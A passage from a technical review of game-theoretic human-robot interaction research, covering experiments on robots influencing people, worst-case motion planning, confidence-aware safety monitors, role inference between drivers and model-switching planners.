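This is lowest at $v = 3$, where her cost is 4.5 instead of 5. She has become the leader without knowing anything about the robot's objective.

In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule that made its number depend on the participant's. It tried two versions of the rule, estimated how the participant responded, and used that estimate to choose a better rule. Over repeated rounds, the two moved towards an equilibrium in which each correctly anticipates the other's reactions. The change was statistically significant for the rules they followed, but not for the resulting actions.

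In the third experiment, the machine varied how strongly it reacted to the participant, measured the effect on its own cost, and kept adjusting in the direction that lowered that cost. Participants' choices ended near the point that was best for the machine, at their own expense. In the two-driver example, a robot could follow the rule $u = 3 + 3v$, becoming more assertive as the human driver does. Her best choice is then 0.375. Compared with leading with a fixed plan, this rule lowers the robot's cost from 4.5 to about 2.8 and raises hers from 6.75 to about 8.4.

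These results are compatible with Dragan's objection that people don't solve games in everyday tasks. The participants could not have computed an equilibrium, because they never saw the machine's actions. They found a good response by moving the mouse and watching the bar. Someone who reasons poorly about an unfamiliar car at a junction may therefore reach an equilibrium with a machine they have used many times.

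This is fairly strong evidence that people can learn to play an equilibrium when feedback is immediate and mistakes have minor consequences. Driving and physical work rarely offer such feedback. A driver has no bar showing her the cost of letting a car in, and she usually meets each car only once. The experiments also suggest that a designer can't choose the right equilibrium from the cost functions alone, since the outcome depended on how the machine adapted.

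### Influence that wears off

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, studied repeated encounters in simulated driving. Their automated car used the best-response model, with a reward for slowing the human driver down and a penalty for collisions. Participants earned points for moving forward, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Each participant met the car 36 times, split equally among a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

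The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores, so that improving skill would not be mistaken for adaptation to the car.

The car influenced people at first, but the effect faded. Online participants passed it significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The in-person drivers also travelled significantly further in their last encounters in all three settings.

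This is good evidence against treating a driver's first reaction as permanent, but it doesn't show that drivers stopped choosing best responses. Once a driver expects the car to cut in, she may see in time that she can go around it, which could be a better response than braking. She may also have learned that the car would avoid a collision if she kept going. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also didn't test a second car built on another model, so it can't show whether a different approach would have kept influencing drivers.

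In the third mouse experiment, by contrast, the machine's influence grew. This could be because that machine kept learning from the participant's behaviour, while the car solved the same game each time. It could also be because the participant could move only along a line, whereas a driver can change lanes.

Sagheb and colleagues propose making the robot harder to predict, for example by adding small random changes to its actions or by rewarding it for keeping people unsure whether avoiding a collision is one of its goals. In an experiment where people repeatedly crossed a delivery drone's path, they report that unpredictability helped the drone keep influencing people across 25 interactions. But in the pilot by Bansal and colleagues, the robot that people seemed to find hardest to learn also caused the most safety stops. A designer who uses unpredictability to keep people yielding should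 check that it doesn't also make collisions more likely.

### People who switch to the robot's way

A best-response model requires the robot to know the person's objective. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) replace that model with a simple rule for how people change their minds. In their main example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The robot prefers to face the door because this gives its sensor a clear view, but the person may try to turn the table the other way, and the table doesn't move while they disagree.

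Each way of doing the task is a *mode*. The person follows mode $\mu_H$ and works out the robot's mode, $\mu_R$, from the last $k$ steps. At the next step, she switches with probability $\alpha$, called her *adaptability*:

$$P(\text{follow } \mu_R) = \alpha, \qquad P(\text{keep } \mu_H) = 1-\alpha$$

The full version, called the *bounded-memory adaptation model*, also leaves a small chance of an unexpected action. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) argues that it is reasonable to assume a short memory for carrying a table, because the person has little time to choose. A short memory also reduces computation. With two modes for each partner, there are four combinations per step and over a million possible histories after ten steps. If only the last step matters, the robot needs to track just four.

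The robot treats the person's adaptability, $\alpha$, as hidden and learns it by insisting on its own mode for a while. Suppose it considers two kinds of people equally likely, those who never switch and those with an adaptability of 0.75. If the person refuses to switch once, the probability that they are the first kind rises from 50% to 80%, and after a second refusal it rises to 94%.

How long the robot should insist depends on how much it would gain. Suppose facing the door is worth 5 more than facing away, and each further step of disagreement subtracts 1. If the robot knew $\alpha$ and kept insisting, it would expect $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ more steps of disagreement. Insisting is therefore better than giving way only if $\alpha$ is above about 17%.

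The rule doesn't account for whether the robot's preferred mode is better for the person. In the model, she is as likely to follow the robot into a bad plan as into a good one, so the designer has to make sure that the preferred mode is worth following.

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran three experiments with this model:

| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Table carrying, online with video | 69 | People were significantly more likely to adapt to this robot than to one trained to follow their preference |
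| Repeated table carrying | 43 | No support for the idea that growing trust would make stubborn people more willing to adapt |
| Crossing a hallway | 58 | People who had not adapted in the table task were less likely to adapt here too |

The hallway result suggests that adaptability is partly a trait that people keep from one task to the next, so a robot might reasonably use what it learned about someone in an earlier task. The repeated table task gives reason not to assume that a stubborn partner will adapt over time.

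Participants in the first experiment also trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always insisted on the better strategy. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) report a p-value of 0.048 for this difference in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants were responding to videos, so they didn't feel the weight of a table or risk dropping it.

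A later study, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), had participants steer a real robot arm with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. After they chose which bottle to take first, the researchers set the robot to treat the other one as the better choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that many participants adapted, so the team performed better than with a robot that simply followed them, and trust ratings were comparable. But the researchers had told participants in advance that the robot might not follow their inputs, which may have made them more willing to adapt.

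### Learning one part of the robot's plan

The mode-switching model assumes that the person can adopt the robot's whole way of working at once. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this assumption in their table-clearing task by comparing the model with one in which a person learns the payoffs of only the action she has just seen. The table shows how many objects end up in the bins, depending on what each partner does.

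| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | She also moves a bin | She also empties a water bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, she has no reason to move the bin or empty the bottle, because she doesn't know that the robot will knock the bin over or that the full bottle is too heavy for it. The researchers assumed that she would learn from a failure with a probability of 90%. In the *complete* model, she learns everything from any failure, so the robot starts with the closest bottle, which yields 1 instead of 0, and goes for both bottles in the next two rounds. In the *partial* model, she learns about the heavy bottle only when the robot tries to lift it, so the robot goes for both bottles from the start.

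Sixty people each worked with one version of the robot for three rounds. The total reward was 42% higher with the partial model when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% higher when, after each round, the experimenter asked people what they had learned and told the robot (p < 0.001 for the overall effect of the model). Because the robots differed in their model of how people learn, this is a much more direct test than a comparison with an unrelated planner.

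When the robot had to infer what people had learned, the complete model predicted that watching the robot knock over the bin would usually teach them to empty the bottle, but six of the ten people in that group did not empty it in the second round. The partial model was closer but not exact. Three of eleven people emptied the bottle in the first round, before they had any reason to. By the second round, 73% had learned to empty it, compared with the predicted 90%, and by the third, everyone had.

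The experiment covers one task, with participants from a university campus who saw an error message about the robot's motors when it failed. Other people might learn more slowly. In simulations of randomly generated tasks, the partial model also did better across a wide range of interaction lengths, but its advantage shrank in long interactions because the simulated people eventually learned the true payoffs with either robot. A designer should therefore score a model separately for early and late rounds, since an average over a long trial could hide the mistakes a new user sees on the first day.

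## Guarding against a wrong model of the person

A model that predicts most people well will still be wrong about some of them, and the robot has to act before it can tell whether the model fits the person it has met. A designer can have the robot plan for the worst the person might do, check during the encounter how well the model predicts the person, or switch models partway through. These safeguards slow the robot down or take more computation, and each relies on assumptions that can also fail.

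### Treating the person as an opponent

The most cautious assumption is that the person will do whatever is worst for the robot. This turns the interaction into a *zero-sum game*, in which the robot minimises its cost $C_R$ and the person maximises it. If the robot commits to a plan first, the lowest cost it can guarantee is the *upper value*. If the person commits first and the robot responds, the result is the *lower value*:

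$$\overline{V}(x^0) = \min_{\mathbf{u}_R}\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} C_R(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H), \qquad \underline{V}(x^0) = \max_{\mathbf{u}_H}\min_{\mathbf{u}_R} C_R(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H)$$

The upper value is never below the lower value, and the risk of collision often makes it higher. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor and each picks a side. The robot's penalty is 10 if they pick the same side and 0 if they don't. The lower value is 0 because a robot that moves second can take the free side. The upper value is 10 because an opponent who moves second can always block the robot.

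Christie and Losey plan for the upper value, because a robot that is safe against the worst response is safe against every other. This is pessimistic, because few people want a collision and nobody can see the robot's whole plan in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi methods are less pessimistic about what the person can see, since they solve a feedback version of the game in which both players react to the current state at every instant.

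Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance between the robot and the person minus the smallest safe distance. The value $V(x,t)$ is the largest margin that the robot can be sure of keeping from time $t$ until the horizon ends at time 0. It equals $\ell(x)$ at the end, and before that it satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} \nabla V^\top f(x,u_R,u_H),\;\; \ell(x) - V\Big\} = 0$$

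Here $f$ is the state's rate of change. The max–min term is the rate at which the margin changes when the robot does all it can to increase it and the person does all she can to reduce it. The term $\ell(x) - V$ prevents the guaranteed margin from exceeding the current one. The states where $V$ is zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the person could force a collision whatever the robot did.

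Software usually solves this equation on a grid, which limits the method to about five state variables. In Christie and Losey's simulated driving task, the exact solution took over an hour. They could not compute it for two robot arms with 26 state variables.

### A random search for the worst case

Christie and Losey's own method, Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic games (MCLQ), needs no grid:

1. The software approximates the dynamics as linear and the robot's cost as quadratic. It solves this simpler game and simulates the solution to get a first plan for each player.
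2. It holds the robot's plan fixed and makes random changes to the person's plan. It keeps every change that raises the robot's cost. If a change lowers the cost by $d$, the software keeps it with probability $e^{-\kappa d}$.
3. It makes a random change to the robot's plan and applies the opposite test, which favours changes that lower the cost.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. At the next time step, it searches again from the new state.

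The number $\kappa$ controls how often the search accepts a change for the worse. If $d$ is 2, the search accepts such a change 14% of the time with $\kappa = 1$ and almost never with $\kappa = 10$. Occasionally accepting these changes lets the search leave a poor local solution.

An opponent with complete freedom would keep the robot away from people altogether. The designer therefore limits how far the person's plan can be from a prediction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H$:

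$$\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H - \mathbf{u}_H\|^2 \le \lambda$$

In the two-driver example, the robot's cost is $(u-3)^2 + uv$. Suppose the robot predicts that the person will choose $v = 2$ and prepares for the worst choice within the limit.

| $\lambda$ | Robot's plan $u$ | Highest cost within the limit | Cost if she chooses 2 | Cost if she chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 8.25 |
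| 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 16 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 4 increases the robot's cost by 1 if the person does as predicted and lowers it by 1 if she chooses 4. At $\lambda = 16$, the robot gives way completely. The guarantee covers only people who stay within the limit. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot's cost cannot exceed 6.75 if she chooses 3 or less, but the cost rises to 8.25 if she chooses 4.

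The limit applies to the sum of squared differences over the whole plan. In a plan with 30 steps, $\lambda = 1$ allows the person to differ from the prediction by one unit in a single step, or by about 0.18 in every step. A designer who lengthens the plan without raising $\lambda$ therefore assumes the person is more predictable.

Christie and Losey prove little about how well the search performs in the time a robot has. When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the first guess is already the equilibrium, if one exists. In other games, the two random searches approach their target distributions as the number of search steps grows without limit, and those distributions concentrate on the best plans only as $\kappa$ also grows. The researchers acknowledge that a finite search may not return an optimal plan, but they estimate how likely it is to come close. In an example with four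 state variables, ten time steps, a quadratic cost and $\kappa = 10$, the probability of ending within one unit of the best trajectory approaches 99% as the search gets longer.

The published pseudocode also has a weakness that this estimate does not cover. Step 3 scores the robot's new plan against the person's response to its old plan. In the corridor, the search would keep finding the other side free and could finish with a cost of 0 when the upper value is 10. A designer who needs a worst-case figure should at least repeat step 2 for the final plan, although a random search can still miss a worse response.

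### Simulated people and a real drone

Christie and Losey ran 100 simulations in each of three tasks: moving to a point, driving, and picking up objects next to another robot arm. MCLQ took less computing time than the other methods, and its costs were the closest to those of the exact solution where one was available. All the methods had similar costs in the first task, which had linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The simulated people pursued their own goals with some random error rather than working against the robot, so the results show how well the robot does around ordinary people but not in the worst case.

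In another simulation, the robot crossed a space with between one and ten people. As $\lambda$ increased, the robot had fewer collisions but took longer paths. A tester can tell that the limit is too high if the robot takes long detours around people who are moving as predicted, and too low if it nearly collides with people who are not moving as predicted.

The robot still needs a good model of the person, because the limit is measured from that model's prediction. Christie and Losey tested people who ignored the robot, avoided it or followed it. Collisions were generally least frequent when the robot's model matched the person's behaviour. When the model predicted that people would follow the robot, the robot kept further away from them and made less progress towards its goal.

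In the user study, 24 people collected blocks from around a room and built a tower while a small drone circled the central table. Each person worked for five minutes with a drone that used MCLQ and five minutes with one that used the iterative linear-quadratic method. The researchers counted a collision whenever the drone came within half a metre of the person.

| Measure | Result with MCLQ | p-value |
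|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer | < 0.001 |
| Circuits completed | More, but not significantly | 0.14 |
| Feeling of safety | Higher | < 0.05 |
| Drone seemed attentive | More | < 0.05 |
| Drone seemed predictable | More, but not significantly | 0.073 |

The paper labels its test statistics as F-values, but the reported p-values fit t-values better. For the number of circuits, an F-value of 1.50 would give p = 0.23, whereas a t-value of 1.50 gives the reported 0.14. This looks like a labelling error, which is little reason to doubt the result. The study is good evidence that the refined search made this drone safer without slowing it down. It compared two game solvers, so it doesn't show whether a drone with an ordinary forecast would have done worse.

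### Checking the model during the encounter

A fixed safety margin can't correct every wrong model, because the same model can make the robot too cautious with one person and too bold with another. *AToM* (2025), a study of motion prediction over repeated encounters, gives an example from a simulated doorway. With one of the predictors tested, the robot tended to wait even when the person meant to let it through. The same predictor led to collisions in 7 of 15 rounds, when the person moved fast or meant to go first.

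Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, adjust the worst case to how well a model is working. Their simulated robot car has an ordinary planner and a separate safety monitor, which takes over when the other car reaches the edge of the backward reachable tube. The monitor guards only against actions that a leader-follower game makes plausible. It keeps a joint belief about the person's role and about $\beta$, which here measures how well the game describes her and can be 0.1, 1 or 20. At each step, the monitor does the following:

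1. It updates the belief from the last two seconds of driving.
2. It predicts the person's possible trajectories under that belief and discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It takes the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining trajectories as her limits.
4. It looks up the tube for those limits in a set computed in advance.

The calculation has five variables, which are the two cars' relative position (two coordinates), their relative heading and their two speeds, so it is barely small enough to do on a grid. If the driver behaves unexpectedly, the belief shifts towards the lowest $\beta$. Almost any trajectory is then plausible, so the monitor goes back to guarding against everything the driver's car can physically do.

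Suppose the robot car pulls in ahead of a driver at the same speed. She can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared and the robot at up to 2, so she could gain 4 metres on it in two seconds. A gap of less than 4 metres is inside the full tube. If the model predicts that she will accelerate at no more than 3, the robot needs a gap of only 2 metres.

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each kind of driver in each setting. The table gives the percentage of time steps in which the monitor took over and the gain in the robot's reward from using the adaptive tube.

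| Setting | Simulated driver | Full tube | Adaptive tube | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Follows the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout | Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway | Follows the game | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway | Follows it with errors | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

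No simulation using either tube ended in a collision, although 20 collision-free runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. Two further tests at the roundabout show that the monitor needs both the confidence check and the game. When the researchers removed the check, the monitor relied completely on the game. It took over in only 11.3% of time steps with the distracted driver, and 25% of those interactions ended in a collision. When they kept the check but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot, there were no collisions, but the monitor took over in 24.7% of time steps with a driver who was in fact making room, about as often as with the full tube.

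A low override rate is therefore a good sign only if the person behaves as predicted. Testers should look for cases where the monitor rarely intervenes but the person's actions keep falling outside its limits, which indicates confidence in a wrong model.

The monitor can also react too late. Suppose the game gives a 98% chance that the driver brakes, while the low-confidence model gives 60%. If the robot is 95% sure that the game describes her and she doesn't brake, its confidence falls only to 49%. A second failure to brake lowers it to about 5%. By then the robot may have pulled in with a gap of 3 metres, which was safe under the narrower limits. When the limits widen, it is already inside the full tube, and no action can guarantee safety. The guarantee holds only over the two-second horizon and while the driver stays within the monitor's limits.

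Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers. The adaptive tube flagged significantly fewer of them as unsafe than the full tube did, but still flagged some. This suggests that even the adaptive monitor is more cautious than human drivers. A replay can't show how the other driver would have reacted if the monitor had taken over.

Faster software shortens one part of the delay. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) track several possible goals and values of $\beta$ for each walker and simulate many possible paths in parallel on a graphics processor. They update their predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They note that slow predictions had forced robots in earlier demonstrations to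 move slowly. At 125 updates a second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about a centimetre between updates, although the robot may still need several observations to recognise that she has changed her mind. Their example also assumes that she heads for her goal without reacting to the robot, the same assumption that made Tian and colleagues' monitor intervene so often.

A robot can also set its safety margin from measured prediction errors. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning the robot's path and simulating how people would react to it. *Conformal prediction* then sets the margin large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors. With 100 simulated errors and a target of 95%, for example, the margin is the 96th smallest error. Simulating reactions to the robot avoids calibrating the margin on people who were reacting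 only to each other, but the coverage depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

### Working out who is leading

A robot may be right about what a person wants but wrong about who expects to go first. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) infer whether the person expects to lead or follow from how the person drives. In their model, a follower picks the trajectory with the best worst-case outcome. A leader assumes that the other driver is such a follower, so both drivers can think they are leading.

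At each step, the robot predicts where the other car would be if its driver were leading and if she were following, and compares both predictions with what it sees. Suppose a leader would have travelled 12 metres and a follower 10, and the typical error is 1 metre. If the car has travelled 11.5 metres, the probability that the driver is leading rises from 50% to 73%.

The driver also forms a belief about the robot's role and may switch to the opposite role. The robot estimates the chance that she switches as $\hat{p}_a$, while the true chance is $p_a$. The robot plans for four cases, because she can have either role now and either role later. It requires a 98% chance of keeping a safe distance, calculated from its own model.

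He and colleagues simulated an intersection 1,000 times for each case. When both cars used the basic leader-follower model, a driver who began as the leader always went first. The table shows how often the robot went first when it planned to change the driver's mind.

| Driver's first role | True chance of switching, $p_a$ | Robot's estimate, $\hat{p}_a$ | Robot goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
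| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.98 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |

Lowering the estimate from 0.98 to 0.95 stopped the robot from ever going ahead of a driver who began as the leader. He and colleagues trace this to the 98% safety requirement. An estimate of 0.98 leaves a 2% chance that she doesn't switch, the most this requirement allows, while 0.95 leaves a 5% chance. A tester who lowered the estimate only from 1.00 to 0.98 would see a modest effect and miss the sudden change to excess caution.

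Overestimating the chance mattered much less, perhaps because the driver had many opportunities to switch. With a 30% chance at each step, she would switch within five steps 83% of the time. There were no collisions in any of the cases. However, the 98% requirement is reliable only if the probabilities used to check it are accurate, and the simulated drivers followed the type of model that the robot assumed. Real drivers may stop yielding as they get used to the robot, which happened in Sagheb and colleagues' experiment.

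Role inference can also make two cars switch roles back and forth together. Suppose both start as leaders, and each always takes the opposite of the other's last role. Both yield at the same moment, then both go. If each switches with probability one half, they end up in different roles half the time, so it takes two rounds on average to settle who goes first. The tests by He and colleagues started two adapting cars in opposite roles, so they could not reveal this problem.

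Some people are neither leaders nor followers because they haven't noticed the robot or don't care about avoiding it. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the person is concerned about danger, and the robot learns its value from her actions. A robot that can only classify people as leaders or followers might conclude from a distracted driver's steady speed that she is leading. Yielding would then be the right response, but the robot would be wrong to expect her to react if it later tried to influence her.

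### Using a better model only when it helps

The model-switching planner of Sripathy and colleagues protects against a forecast that is too simple for the situation. Planning takes roughly twice as long with its intermediate driver model as with the naive constant-velocity forecast, and four times as long with its fully responsive one, so the planner subtracts a charge for computing time from the reward at each step:

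$$r_{\text{net}} = r_R - c\,T(M)$$

Here $T(M)$ is the time needed to plan with model $M$, and $c$ is the penalty, in units of reward, that the designer sets for each second of planning. Suppose planning takes 0.1 seconds with the naive forecast and 0.4 seconds with the responsive model. If $c$ is 2, the planner switches to the responsive model when the predicted gain in reward at that step is more than 0.6.

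The planner estimates the gain from switching models by making a small adjustment to its current plan, because planning with every model would use the computation that switching is meant to save. To decide whether to move up, it assumes that the best model would have predicted the person's latest action perfectly. If the gain is large enough, it goes straight to that model, because moving up one level at a time could take too long in an emergency. It moves down one level at a time, and after deciding not to move down, it waits three steps before checking again to save computation.

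The planner detects a surprise only after the person has acted, so a tester should look for late reactions. A high penalty on computing time, $c$, makes these delays worse. At the bottleneck, a planner with $c = 0.4$ generally used the better model before and during the manoeuvre, while one with $c = 5$ used it only when the naive forecast was leading to a collision. The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, and even 0.03 was high in the scenario where the robot made room for another driver.

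If the estimated gain stays close to the threshold, the planner could also switch back and forth between models, and the robot's plan could change each time. A designer could prevent this by requiring a larger gain to switch to the better model than to keep using it.

The method also assumes that, on average, models that take longer to compute lead to better plans. This was true in the simulations because the simulated driver responded to the robot. If a real driver is distracted, a model that assumes the driver will respond may be the most dangerous one available, and the planner would switch to it just when a collision was likely. Using a more detailed model therefore doesn't remove the need to check whether it fits the person.

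Switching also reduces average computing time more than it reduces the hardware a robot needs. If a 50-step encounter needs the responsive model for ten steps and the naive one for the rest, planning takes 80 units of time instead of 200, not counting the time spent deciding when to switch. But the computer must be fast enough to run the responsive model during those ten steps, when a delay could do the most harm.
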